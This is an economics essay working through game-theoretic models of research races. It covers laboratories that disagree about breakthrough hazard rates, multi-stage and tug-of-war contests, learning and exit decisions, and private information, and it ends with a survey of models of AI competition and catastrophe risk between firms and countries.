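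Increasing returns weaken this result. In the other half of the combinations (ψ = 2), an extra unit of knowledge is worth more to a firm that already has a lot, which gives the leader a reason to keep building its stock. The laggard spends more than the leader at every gap in only 13% of these cases. In many of the rest, it starts trying to catch up only once it has enough knowledge of its own.

The laggard doesn't necessarily overtake the leader. In one example with ψ = 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge the firms would eventually settle at, and the laggard starts with none. The laggard wins about 14% of the races that end almost immediately. As it catches up, its share of wins among all races finished so far rises to only 28%. The leader can do less and still keep most of its advantage.

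In Doraszelski's model, when competition is most intense also depends on how knowledge adds to the hazard. If each unit adds equally, firms with a given amount of combined knowledge spend the most in total when one knows much more than the other. In 74% of cases with increasing returns, they spend the most when they are level, as in many staged races.

These findings depend on adding a firm's knowledge to its current effort. With enough knowledge, a firm in this model would be sure to win even if it stopped all research, which is implausible for most projects. Doraszelski suggests that if past work were useful only in combination with present work, the leader might have more reason to continue and the laggard might fall further behind. A modeller can choose between these assumptions by considering what would happen if the leader paused. If experiments already under way might still produce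 the breakthrough, the additive version is reasonable. If the leader's knowledge would be useless until its researchers returned to work, stages or a higher λ would represent its lead better.

A laggard may also keep going because it can try a different approach. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) studies firms that repeatedly compete to improve the same product, where one success takes the laggard past the leader. With the standard method, the laggard's research costs rise as it falls further behind, because it has more of the leader's knowledge to acquire. Both firms therefore work hardest when the gap is small. Andrews notes that this need not happen without his assumptions about leapfrogging and rising costs. Hörner (2004) found that effort may not peak at a small gap when firms advance one step at a time.

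Andrews then lets the firms choose an unorthodox method that is less likely to succeed but costs the same no matter how far behind they are. The trailing firm switches to this method once it falls far enough behind, and its effort then stops falling. His example is the search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. In the mid-1980s most researchers expected organic compounds to work best, but two scientists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, neither of them an expert in organic compounds, tried a different class of materials and broke the record.

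If the unorthodox method becomes cheaper, a firm that is far behind works harder. When the gap is small, however, both firms work less, because the laggard has less to fear from falling behind and the leader gains less from pulling away.

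## Put the disagreement into a race with several stages

Falling behind discourages a laboratory that agrees with its rival about λ, but when the two disagree, the effect of a lead depends on which of them holds it. The calculations below use a two-stage race between the optimist (λ = 0.2) and the pessimist (λ = 0.05) from earlier. The prize is still 10, the discount rate is 5%, and an effort of x costs x²/2 a year. The calculations adapt Grossman and Shapiro's backward solution to two different values of λ, and the results are new.

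### Working backwards with two beliefs

As in the race for one breakthrough, each laboratory uses its own λ to value every position. But to predict its rival's effort, it has to use the rival's λ to work out what the rival would gain from a success. The optimist needs to predict what a pessimistic leader will do, even if it thinks that leader is making a mistake.

Each position has four unknowns: the two efforts and the two values. For laboratory i, let S_i be the value of the position after its own next success and F_i the value after its rival's. Then

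x_i = λ_i(S_i − W_i)

rW_i = x_i²/2 − λ_i x_j(W_i − F_i)

Eliminating W_i gives a quadratic for the best response:

x_i² + 2(r/λ_i + x_j)x_i − 2(rS_i + λ_i x_j(S_i − F_i)) = 0

The solution starts from the last position, where each laboratory needs one more success. This is the single-breakthrough race, worth 4.43 to the optimist and 0.97 to the pessimist. When the pessimist needs one success and the optimist two, these values give the optimist S = 4.43 and F = 0, and the pessimist S = 10 and F = 0.97. If the pessimist starts at 0.41, the effort it would exert alone, the optimist's best response is 0.61 and the pessimist's response to that is 0.43. After that, neither figure changes by more than 0.01. The same method solves the position with the optimist ahead, and the two positions together give the values needed to solve the start.

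| Successes still needed | Optimist's effort | Pessimist's effort | Value to each | Optimist's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two each | 0.59 | 0.07 | 3.05 and 0.04 | 92% |
| Optimist one, pessimist two | 0.80 | 0.05 | 6.02 and 0.01 | 98% |
| Pessimist one, optimist two | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.38 and 1.49 | 42% |
| One each | 1.11 | 0.45 | 4.43 and 0.97 | 71% |

The last column gives the true chances for any true value of λ, provided that λ is the same for both laboratories and both stages. The optimist's chance of having the next success equals its share of the total effort. At the start that share is 89%, so its chance of winning is 0.89 × 98% + 0.11 × 42%, or 92%. Both laboratories would calculate the same odds.

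Hammond (2022) notes in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* that, in races to a fixed number of successes, working backwards gives a single equilibrium under reasonable assumptions about costs. In this example, the two best responses also cross only once in each position.

### Eight to one at the start

In the last stage, the optimist exerts about two and a half times as much effort as the pessimist. At the start, it exerts about eight times as much, although each rival's beliefs are the same at both stages.

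In the last stage, both laboratories compete for the same prize of 10. The pessimist's low λ reduces its effort, but its larger gain from a success (9.03 against the optimist's 5.57) partly offsets this. In the first stage, they compete for the right to enter the last one. A first success would be worth 2.97 to the optimist but only 1.45 to the pessimist, and multiplying by each one's λ gives efforts of 0.59 and 0.07. The effect of a low λ therefore compounds across stages, because it makes the current stage look slow and also lowers the value of reaching the next one.

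With three stages, the same laboratories would begin with efforts of about 0.37 and 0.003, a ratio of more than a hundred to one. Most of this gap would exist without rivalry. Working alone on a two-stage project, the optimist would start with an effort of 0.57 and the pessimist with 0.08.

Rivalry can still magnify a small difference when there are many rounds. Hammond studies a tug-of-war in which the players put up a stake in each round and their rewards differ slightly. On a long enough line, a difference of about one part in ten thousand between the rewards changes which player dominates. The player with the smaller reward wins slightly fewer rounds, sees its prospects worsen, and gives up. Hammond's players don't discount the future, so the figure doesn't apply to the laboratories.

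A pessimist who makes so little effort is also easy to drive out. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, a firm must pay a fixed cost to stay active, and it quits if the position it is trying to reach is worth less than the lowest average cost of getting there. Here a fixed cost of 0.003 a year is only about 3% of what the pessimist would spend each year in a level last stage, but it would keep the pessimist from starting while hardly affecting the optimist.

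Adding a stage also makes it harder to say whether disagreement intensifies the race. At the start, the pair's total effort is 0.67. That is 61% more than two laboratories would exert if they agreed on the average of the pair's expected waits, 13% more than if they agreed on the geometric mean of the pair's rates, and 17% less than if they agreed on the arithmetic mean of those rates. With a single stage, the figures were 23% more, 2% more and 15% less.

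### An optimist that falls behind

Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader in their two-stage race always works harder than the laggard. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, found the same when countries race to develop a weapon. But in the example, the laggard works harder when the pessimist leads, with the optimist exerting 0.61 and the pessimist 0.43.

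The pessimistic leader still has more to gain from its next success, which would win the prize, a gain of 8.51. The optimist's next success would only bring it level, a gain of 3.05. The leader's gain is 2.8 times as large, but the optimist thinks each unit of effort is four times as productive as the pessimist thinks it is, so the optimist works harder. The proof assumes that both firms turn effort into progress at the same rate, so that the firm with more to gain always works harder.

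The optimist even works slightly harder after falling behind than it did at the start. Grossman and Shapiro never saw a firm do that in their simulations, although they constructed a special case to show that it was possible. It happens here because the pessimist's effort jumps from 0.07 to 0.43 when it takes the lead, and the optimist responds to the extra competition.

The optimist's persistence makes leapfrogging more likely. When both laboratories believed that λ was 0.1, a laggard had about a one-in-four chance of catching up before the race ended and a 12% chance of winning. The optimistic laggard has a 59% chance of catching up and a 42% chance of winning. As soon as it catches up, it becomes the favourite, with a 71% chance of winning, so it overtakes the leader in Fudenberg and colleagues' sense without needing another success.

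How often this comes up depends on how the race begins. If the laboratories start level, the pessimist makes the first advance only 11% of the time. The reversal matters more when the pessimist is ahead for some other reason, perhaps because it started years earlier or took over a successful project.

For the laggard to work harder, the beliefs also have to be quite far apart. If the geometric mean of the two rates stays at 0.1, the optimist's λ has to be at least 2.8 times the pessimist's. The earlier pair of forecasts from colleagues at the AI Futures Project implied rates that differed by a factor of 1.9. With that gap, the optimist would exert an effort of 0.37 from behind and the pessimist 0.55 in front.

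Models in which firms actually differ in ability give similar reason for caution. *Essays in R&D competition* finds that a laggard with better research ability catches up with the leader only if its advantage is large. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models a two-stage race between firms with different potential for innovation and finds that the leader still invests more than the follower. In the present example neither laboratory is better at research, so an optimist that catches up does so by spending more, and it may be overpaying.

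Disagreement also changes which leader would sell its first-stage result. When both laboratories believed that λ was 0.1, the leader could profitably license that result to the laggard. If the optimist leads, sharing would cost it 1.60 and be worth only 0.95 to the pessimist, so no fee would suit both. If the pessimist leads, sharing would cost it 0.53 and be worth 3.05 to the optimist. Both would accept any fee between those amounts, and the deal would raise racing intensity from 1.04 to 1.57.

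Grossman and Shapiro also considered a patent on the intermediate result, which would force the other laboratory out of the race. If the optimist got the patent, it would value running the last stage alone at 6.10, slightly more than the two laboratories' combined value of 6.04 with the pessimist still racing. If the pessimist got it, the patent would remove the laboratory that thought it had more to gain from continuing. The pessimist would value its monopoly at only 1.72, compared with a combined value of 2.87 if the optimist stayed in.

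### The reversal in a tug-of-war

The next table gives the results for a tug-of-war won by a lead of two, solved by repeated guesses as before.

| Position | Optimist's effort | Pessimist's effort | Optimist's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.60 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Optimist ahead by one | 0.78 | 0.001 | Over 99.9% |
| Pessimist ahead by one | 0.46 | 0.43 | 49% |

When the pessimist leads, the optimist still works harder, but only slightly. In the two-stage race, drawing level puts the optimist one success from the prize, a position worth 4.43. In the tug-of-war, it cancels the pessimist's success and returns both laboratories to the start, a position worth 3.07. The optimist's gain from a success falls from 3.05 to 2.30, and its effort falls in proportion. The pessimist's gain hardly changes, because its next success still wins the prize.

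The optimist is nevertheless more likely to win from behind than in the two-stage race, with a 49% chance instead of 42%. It is less likely to draw level, but if it does, the pessimist has lost its progress and goes back to an effort of 0.06.

Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, proved two results for evenly matched players who don't discount the future and whose chance of winning each round is their share of the effort. The player nearer to victory always works harder, and total effort falls as either player approaches victory. Neither result holds in this example. Total effort is 0.67 when the laboratories are level and 0.89 when the pessimist leads. The contrast is sharper at a discount rate of only 0.5%, where total effort doubles from 0.54 to 1.08, so discounting doesn't explain it. The pessimist barely competes when the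 laboratories are level, but competes harder once it leads because the prize is close and its rival is determined.

A tug-of-war can have more than one equilibrium. Hammond reports that Harris and Vickers' simulations seemed to show five for some cost functions when there are three positions, as there are here. In this example, a search that starts from a guess heavily favouring the pessimist leads back to the same efforts, which is some evidence, though not proof, that there is no other equilibrium.

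### Changing the prize and the discount rate

With these costs, the prize and the discount rate affect the ratio of efforts only through V/r. Multiplying the prize by ten changes the ratio as much as dividing the discount rate by ten, so the table varies only the prize and keeps the discount rate at 5%. The middle columns show the optimist's effort as a multiple of the pessimist's in the two-stage race.

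| Prize | One success needed each | Two needed each | Pessimist a stage ahead | Optimist's chance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 36 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 92% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 84% |

The gap at the start is always wider than the gap in the last stage, but its size depends heavily on the prize and the discount rate, so the eight-to-one ratio is specific to the values used here. A project with two slow stages is worth almost nothing to the pessimist if the prize is small or the laboratories are impatient, but it is worth a serious attempt if the prize is large.

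The reversal disappears when the prize is small or the discount rate is high. At a 5% discount rate, the prize must exceed about 1.7, and with a prize of 10, the discount rate must be below about 30%. Heavy discounting hurts the laggard more than the leader because the laggard has further to go. The reversal is much more fragile in the tug-of-war version, where it is already gone at a 10% discount rate, with the pessimistic leader exerting effort of 0.46 and the optimist 0.32.

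Heavy discounting doesn't favour the leader in every model. Hammond describes Häfner and Konrad's model of a tug-of-war between teams, in which a different team member makes the effort at each position. The leading side exerts more effort when discounting is light, but the trailing side does when it is heavy.

A steeper cost curve weakens the reversal but doesn't remove it. If an effort of x costs x³/3 a year, the optimistic laggard's effort is 0.75 and the pessimistic leader's is 0.61.

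Optimism can't make up for a large enough deficit. If the pessimist needs one success and the optimist needs three, the pessimist exerts effort of 0.42 and the optimist 0.23, which leaves the optimist a 15% chance of winning. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) shows similarly that in a tug-of-war between equals, the frontrunner is almost sure to win once its lead is large enough. But the leader's distance from the finish matters as well as the gap. If the pessimist needs two successes and the optimist three, the optimist exerts 0.38 and the pessimist only 0.08.

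### Agreeing about everything except the last step

So far the optimist has been more optimistic about both stages. But rivals in a dispute over AGI may agree about how quickly ordinary AI systems will improve and disagree only about the step from there to AGI. For example, a scientist may expect language models to keep getting better but doubt that this will lead to AGI.

Suppose both laboratories believe λ is 0.1 in the first stage, but in the last stage the optimist still believes it is 0.2 and the pessimist 0.05. Each applies its estimate for a stage to whichever laboratory is working on that stage.

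| Successes still needed | Optimist's effort | Pessimist's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two each | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Optimist one, pessimist two | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Pessimist one, optimist two | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| One each | 1.11 | 0.45 |

At the start, the optimist exerts 3.3 times the pessimist's effort because they disagree about what completing the first stage is worth, although they agree completely about the work itself. An observer who saw only that stage might wrongly conclude that they disagreed about ordinary progress, or that one of them was short of money.

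When the pessimist leads, the optimist no longer works harder than its rival. It doesn't expect to catch up quickly, because it now accepts the same first-stage rate as the pessimist. It still believes the last stage is easy, so it expects the leader to finish soon. If the agreed first-stage rate were above about 0.115, the optimist would again work harder than the leader.

The laboratories also stop agreeing about the odds once they are working on different stages, because λ no longer cancels. When the pessimist is ahead, the optimist puts its own chance of winning at 22%, while the pessimist puts the optimist's chance at 46%. The optimist expects the leader to succeed soon, but the pessimist expects to be stuck on the last stage long enough for the optimist to catch up. At the start, when either could move ahead, their estimates of the optimist's chance are almost the same, at 81% and 83%.

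### When a lead is hidden or the laggard can gamble

These calculations assume that each laboratory sees its rival's successes immediately. Grossman and Shapiro made the same assumption and acknowledged that delays in observing progress would be realistic but harder to analyse. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms can conceal a first-stage success, so a rival has to interpret their silence.

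If the laboratories disagree about both stages, a pessimist would have trouble concealing its first success, because it would want to raise its effort sixfold. An optimist would raise its effort by only about a third, from 0.59 to 0.80. The optimist would gain little by announcing its lead, because the pessimist would only reduce its effort from 0.07 to 0.05.

The laboratories also have only one way of doing research, and choose only how much of it to do. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a follower is more likely to choose a risky line of research than a safer one that takes the same effort on average. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) lets both contestants choose between steady progress and a method whose results vary widely, and in its basic version only the contestant currently in front can make the discovery. A pessimist that falls behind in such a race could gamble instead of cutting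 its effort to almost nothing, because the gamble could put it in front even if it thinks steady work is too slow. If it gambles, an optimist with a lead would have less than the 98% chance of winning calculated in the two-stage race.

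## Let beliefs change while no breakthrough comes

In the races so far, each laboratory was certain of its λ, so it learned nothing from years without a breakthrough. A laboratory that is unsure of its λ lowers its estimate as years pass without one. Whether the optimist's and pessimist's estimates then move closer together depends on what the two are unsure about, and on whether each thinks the other has evidence it lacks.

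### Doubt about whether it can be done

Suppose a player gives probability p to the breakthrough being feasible. If it is feasible, λ equals some known rate Λ, and if not, λ is zero. Both sides can see the total effort X and its results. The chance of going t years without success is e^(−ΛXt) if the breakthrough is feasible and 1 if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of feasibility, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of those two chances:

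odds after t years = odds today × e^(−ΛXt)

The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, therefore falls by ΛX a year. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) derive an equivalent rule in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* for players who divide their resources between a safe option and a risky one that may never pay. Their players share a prior, but the yearly fall in log-odds doesn't depend on p, so the rule also applies to players who openly disagree. Their log-odds fall at the same rate, so the gap between them stays constant.

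Suppose an optimist gives feasibility a 90% chance and a pessimist gives it 30%. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 7, so the optimist's odds are 21 times the pessimist's. That ratio stays the same however many failures they watch together. Both probabilities eventually approach zero, so the difference between them becomes small, but the ratio of the probabilities grows. The optimist's estimate of the average λ starts at three times the pessimist's and approaches 21 times.

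### Doubt about how hard it is

Other players are sure that the breakthrough will come some day and unsure only how much effort it will take. The gamma distribution is a convenient description of such a belief, because it keeps its shape as evidence comes in. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. Roughly speaking, the player believes what somebody would who had already seen a successes in b units of effort. After t more years of failure at total effort X, the mean is

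a/(b + Xt)

If two players have the same a and different values of b, the difference matters less and less as failures accumulate. The table compares the two kinds of doubt. In both cases the optimist begins with an average λ of 0.09 and the pessimist with 0.03, and the two sides together exert a constant two units of effort. Players who doubt feasibility have Λ = 0.1 and the priors above. Players with the other kind of doubt have a = 0.9, with b = 10 for the optimist and 30 for the pessimist.

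| Years without success | Doubts feasibility: optimist | Doubts feasibility: pessimist | Doubts difficulty: optimist | Doubts difficulty: pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.0055 | 0.030 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0008 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

After thirty years without a breakthrough, the players who are unsure only about the difficulty have estimates that differ by less than a third. This convergence depends on which parameters they disagree about. If they had the same b and the optimist's a were three times the pessimist's, the optimist's estimate would always be three times as high.

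A modeller can choose between the two kinds of doubt by asking each forecaster how she would change her estimate after ten more years of failure. The pessimist's answer is more useful here, because she would cut her estimate by more than 80% if she doubts feasibility, but by 40% if her pessimism is about difficulty.

Published quantiles can also be used to estimate a. If effort is constant and beliefs follow a gamma distribution, the wait until the 75% point is 1 + 2^(1/a) times the median wait. In the Metaculus forecast of October 2025, that multiple was 2.6, so a is about 1.5. Under the fitted belief, the 25% point comes at 0.36 of the median wait, close to the forecasters' 0.39. As before, a crowd whose members never change their minds could produce the same pattern.

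### When each side gives up

Suppose each laboratory exerts one unit of effort, at a cost of c a year, until it quits for good. Another year of research brings an expected prize of about pΛV, so it is worth its cost while the laboratory's belief p is above c/(ΛV). *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) uses this exit rule in a race between two firms. With a prize V of 10, a cost c of 0.2 a year and Λ at 0.1, a laboratory should quit when its belief falls to 20%.

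The rule doesn't depend on the rival, because a rival makes the laboratory less likely to win the race but hardly changes its own chance of success in any short period. The laboratory also has no reason to continue below 20% just to learn more, because a success ends the race and the knowledge would have no further use. Keller and colleagues' players do have that reason, since their risky option can pay out repeatedly. They also do too little research, because each can wait for the others to find out whether the option works. In a winner-take-all race, a laboratory that waits for its rival to find out loses if the rival succeeds.

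While both laboratories are working, each one's log-odds fall by 0.2 a year. The pessimist starts at 30% and quits when it reaches 20%, after 2.7 years. By then the optimist has fallen only from 90% to 84%. It then works alone, so its log-odds fall half as fast, and it quits 30.4 years after the pessimist.

If the breakthrough is feasible, there is a 97% chance that somebody makes it before the optimist quits. If it isn't, the optimist spends a total of 6.6, two thirds of the prize's value, before quitting.

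The pessimist's failed research is evidence to the optimist, even though the optimist thinks the pessimist's opinion is wrong. Because of it, the optimist stops after 33.1 years instead of 35.8. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) finds that a firm may exploit this effect. In its model, each firm chooses between an established method and a new one that may not work. If patents are strong, the weaker firm keeps trying the new method for longer than its own chances justify, because its failures will persuade the stronger firm to give up on the method sooner.

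Das and Klein also describe a 2018 model by Wong, one of the few in which the firms' prior probabilities differ. The technology may work for one firm and not for the other, so neither learns anything from its rival's failures. Whatever the strength of patent protection, either the pessimistic firm quits later or the optimistic firm quits sooner than would maximise their joint gain. Wong's firms may have different beliefs about their own projects without disagreeing about a shared technology.

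Players who are unsure only about the difficulty also quit at very different times, even though their estimates converge. In the table's example, with the same costs, research stops being worthwhile when the average λ falls to 0.02. The pessimist reaches that point after 7.5 years and the optimist 20 years later.

### Effort that fades

A laboratory that can vary its effort will cut back gradually as its belief falls. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, studied firms that don't know the hazard rate. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, invest less and may leave the race. At any given belief, a firm tends to invest more when it has more rivals. But more rivals also produce more failures, which make beliefs fall faster, so firms in a crowded race don't necessarily invest more at every date.

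New calculations for the running example, with yearly payments and Λ at 0.1, illustrate both results. The earlier effort rule needs one more term, because research that fails lowers the laboratory's belief and with it the value of its place in the race. Writing W′ for the rate at which W rises with p, the rule becomes

x = pΛ(V − W − (1 − p)W′)

| Belief that the breakthrough is feasible | Effort of each of two laboratories | Effort of a laboratory alone |
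|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

At every belief in the table, a laboratory with a rival works harder than one without. But if all three laboratories start at 90%, the lone laboratory works harder than each competitor after about thirteen years, because it learns more slowly. The competitors' beliefs take about twenty years to fall to 50%. By then each competitor has cut its effort from 0.69 to 0.40, while the lone laboratory still exerts 0.48. The competitors' combined effort is still higher than the lone laboratory's.

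No laboratory in this example ever quits, but if staying active had even a small fixed cost, every laboratory would eventually quit, and the pessimists would quit first.

### When a rival gets halfway

Failures leave the gap in log-odds unchanged, but a success can close it at once. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi 1991), a rival's intermediate success discourages the laggard by putting the rival ahead. But the success is also good news, because it suggests that the project is easier than the laggard feared.

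*Dynamic R&D Competition under Information Asymmetry* (Sarıkaya, 2011) summarises Choi's model of a two-stage race. The first stage may be impossible to complete, while both firms know the hazard of the second, and a firm's yearly cost is the same in both. Choi's example is the IBM discovery in superconductivity mentioned earlier. The new material still worked only at temperatures far too low for practical use, but it encouraged others to look for materials that would work at higher ones.

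Some invented figures show when the good news outweighs the bad. The prize is 100, the discount rate is 5%, each firm pays 1 a year, and each stage has a hazard of 0.1 if it is possible. Once the rival's success has proved the first stage possible, the laggard's place in the race is worth 10.4. If both firms had already known that the stage was possible, each place would have been worth 20.3 at the start, so the rival's success would roughly halve the value of the laggard's place. If both had given the stage only a 30% chance of being possible, each place would have been worth 1.3 at the start, so the rival's success would multiply that value by eight. The two effects cancel when both firms give the stage about a 69% chance of being possible.

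A leader may therefore prefer to hide its progress. In this example, its position is worth 50.4 if the laggard carries on and 60 if the laggard gives up. A laggard at 30% that saw no one succeed would give up within four years. Choi suggests that the uncertainty might help explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) finds that in a two-stage race where firms are also unsure what type of rival they face, a firm announces a first-stage success if it comes early enough and otherwise hides it.

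A public first success would also settle a disagreement about whether the first stage is possible, because the optimist and the pessimist would both become certain that it is, however far apart they had been. An early success wouldn't resolve a disagreement about the last stage.

### What a rival reveals by staying

In the models so far, everyone has seen the same evidence. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies two firms that share a prior about the hazard rate but each start with a private signal about it. After that, each firm sees only whether the other is still in the race and whether anyone has won. A firm that quits can't return.

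A rival that stays must have had a fairly good signal, or it would have left by now. Each firm therefore takes the other's presence as encouragement. When one quits, the survivor can work out exactly how good the quitter's signal was, and it is always worse than the survivor had assumed. If the survivor was already close to leaving, it follows immediately and wishes it had left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse. The opposite mistake, the quitter's curse, happens when a firm leaves and its rival carries on, because the quitter learns that the rival's signal was better than the quitter had assumed.

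The following example uses the gamma version of their model with new figures. The prize is 10, and both firms start with a = 1 and b = 10. Each has run a secret pilot project until it produced one success. The first firm's pilot took 9.1 units of effort and the second firm's took 16, so the first has better news about the technology. But the first firm has higher costs, 0.55 a year against 0.50.

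| | First firm quits after | Second firm quits after |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots are public | 9.7 years | 15.2 years |
| Each pilot is private | 14.3 years | 14.3 years |

If the pilots are public, the firms have the same estimate of λ, and the one with higher costs leaves more than five years before the other. If the pilots are private, the second firm plans to leave after 15.3 years. Just before the first firm quits, the second estimates the average λ at 0.051, slightly above the 0.050 needed to cover its costs. It infers from the exit that the first firm's pilot took 9.1 units, longer than it had hoped. Its estimate falls to 0.047, so it leaves too.

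The firms spend a combined 28.6 years on research with private pilots and 24.9 with public ones. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) similarly finds that players who can see one another's experiments but not the results always experiment more than they would if the results were public.

Moscarini and Squintani compare their research race with a war of attrition, in which two sides use up resources to stay in until one gives up. A rival's persistence is bad news in a war of attrition because the more determined side will win. In the research race, it gives a firm no reason to lower its estimate of its own chance of a discovery, so firms are willing to stay much longer.

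### An advantage in knowing less

In Awaya and Krishna's model, an established firm and a startup each run a private test of whether a breakthrough is feasible. The firms are identical except that the established firm's test is more accurate. In the equilibrium that Awaya and Krishna describe, the startup wins at least as often as the established firm, and in many cases more often.

Suppose the firms share a prior of 50%, and the established firm's test is right 90% of the time and the startup's 75%. The costs and prize are the same as in the earlier exit example, so a firm quits when its belief falls to 20%. If the established firm's test goes badly, its belief falls to 10% and it never enters. It could enter and wait to learn the startup's result, but that would come too late to justify the expense. The startup enters whatever its own test result, because it can see at once whether the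 established firm has entered.

| Established firm's test | Startup's test | What happens if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Both quit after 23.4 years |
| Good | Bad | Both quit after 12.4 years |
| Bad | Good | The startup works alone for 2.9 years |
| Bad | Bad | Nobody does any research |

When both firms are in the race, they have equal chances. The startup's advantage comes entirely from the third row, where it races alone. Overall, the startup wins 22.8% of the time and the established firm 21.9%. Without a rival, the established firm would succeed 44% of the time and the startup 38%, so competition turns the established firm's lead into a slight lead for the startup.

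Awaya and Krishna prove that there is no other equilibrium if the established firm's information is much better than the startup's, and their argument shows the same for this example. The established firm still wouldn't gain by making its test less accurate. A more accurate test helps the established firm, but it also helps the startup, which can infer the result from whether the established firm enters.

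Awaya and Krishna point out that the startup in the third row is behaving rationally, though it might look overconfident to an outsider because it pursues a project that a better-informed firm has rejected. It knows what the established firm's absence means and has lowered its estimate from 75% to 25%.

### Testing for private information

If rivals have private information, a laboratory's belief that the breakthrough is feasible should rise, or at least fall more slowly, when a rival persists, and should fall when a rival exits. Neither effect should occur if the rivals openly disagree. In the first exit example, the optimist put the probability of feasibility at 84% both just before and just after the pessimist quit. Its belief then fell more slowly, but only because one laboratory was producing failures instead of two.

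The difference can be large. The startup with a good test starts with a belief of 75% and gives up after 2.9 years if the established firm stays out. If it held the same belief in open disagreement, it would think the established firm was wrong and carry on alone for 24.8 years.

A modeller applying the test needs each side's forecasts from shortly before and after the other side does something surprising. Effort is a poor substitute for forecasts, since it can change when beliefs don't. In the race with yearly bills, for example, a laboratory cuts its effort when its rival quits, even if its estimate of λ hasn't changed. The modeller also has to allow for public results. A rival that persists without success produces failures that everybody can see, and those should lower beliefs whether or not anybody has private information.

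Moscarini and Squintani propose a simpler test based on exit dates. If firms with different costs abandon a line of research at almost the same time, an observer can suspect private information, because firms with the same public evidence would usually leave one by one. Open disagreement produces joint exits only by coincidence. They also treat very different exit dates among very similar firms as a sign of private information, but open disagreement can produce the same pattern. The openly disagreeing laboratories in the exit example had identical costs and abilities and quit thirty years apart.

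Bad news that everybody receives at once can also cause a joint exit. Moscarini and Squintani's example is the fifth-generation computer, a massively parallel design that teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe pursued from the mid-1980s and all abandoned in the early 1990s. Awaya and Krishna say that the American and British firms followed the Japanese out, which fits the survivor's curse. But Moscarini and Squintani mention that the few machines produced had failed commercially. Those failures were public, so the teams may have been reacting to the market rather than to each other.

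Rivals can also differ in both their priors and their evidence. A laboratory that changes its forecast when its rival quits must think the rival knew something, but the two may still disagree after sharing everything they know. Measuring the gap between their forecasts in log-odds shows how much of it is due to each cause. If the rivals agree about how informative each piece of evidence is, sharing it moves each one's log-odds by the weight of the evidence it lacked, and any remaining gap comes from their priors.

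### Results that arrive late

Laboratories often have to wait for results. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study a race in which every investment takes a fixed time to succeed or fail. Investors arrive one after another, and each decides once how much of a fixed sum to put into a technology that may not work. They share a belief about whether it works and can see all past investments, but not yet the results of the most recent ones.

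Without the delay, everyone invests the full amount until the shared belief falls to a threshold, and then investment stops for good. The delay adds the risk that someone who invested recently has already succeeded without anyone knowing. If the delay is long, that risk eventually becomes high enough for investors to hold back. Once the pending results turn out to be failures, the risk falls and investment resumes.

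In Klein and colleagues' numerical example, an investor facing no competition would need a belief of at least 29% to invest. If investors begin at 40%, they invest fully for about half of the delay and invest nothing for the other half. The paper's formulas imply that the second burst of investment starts at 40% of the full amount and the third at 13%. If investors begin at 90%, they invest fully for 3.7 times the length of the delay, then invest less and less without breaks.

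The breaks disappear if each extra unit of investment costs more than the last, although investment can still rise and fall. Investment becomes even more irregular if investors can choose when to invest, because they then invest in a burst once every delay until they are too pessimistic to continue.

Over the whole race, the investors put in as much as a single funding agency would, but at the wrong times. The agency would also vary its spending, because it would sometimes wait for the results of existing projects before paying for more.

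A pause in research can therefore mislead anyone trying to work out a rival's beliefs. For every investor who holds back during such a pause, a more pessimistic investor puts money in later.

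## Give the two sides different timelines in models of AI competition

Researchers use most recent models of AI competition to study safety, asking when rivals will take risks and what might persuade them to slow down, so in several of these models the hazard refers to a disaster, not a breakthrough. Confusing the two can reverse a result, because a laboratory works harder if it expects a breakthrough soon but may stop if it expects a disaster soon.

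### What is random in each model

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) contains the model most similar to the races solved earlier. In this report for RAND, an American research organisation, two countries decide in each round whether to accelerate. AGI arrives with the same probability in every round, whatever the countries decide, and both agree on that probability.

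In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm's capability grows exactly as fast as the firm chooses. The only random event is a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The hazard of this disaster depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond the safe level. In equilibrium, the firms race if the hazard is low and keep to a safe pace if it is high. In between, either can happen.

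*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier, models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops can't start again. The hazard of disaster rises with the leading firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. In one version, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the firms trust each other too little, both race until disaster strikes.

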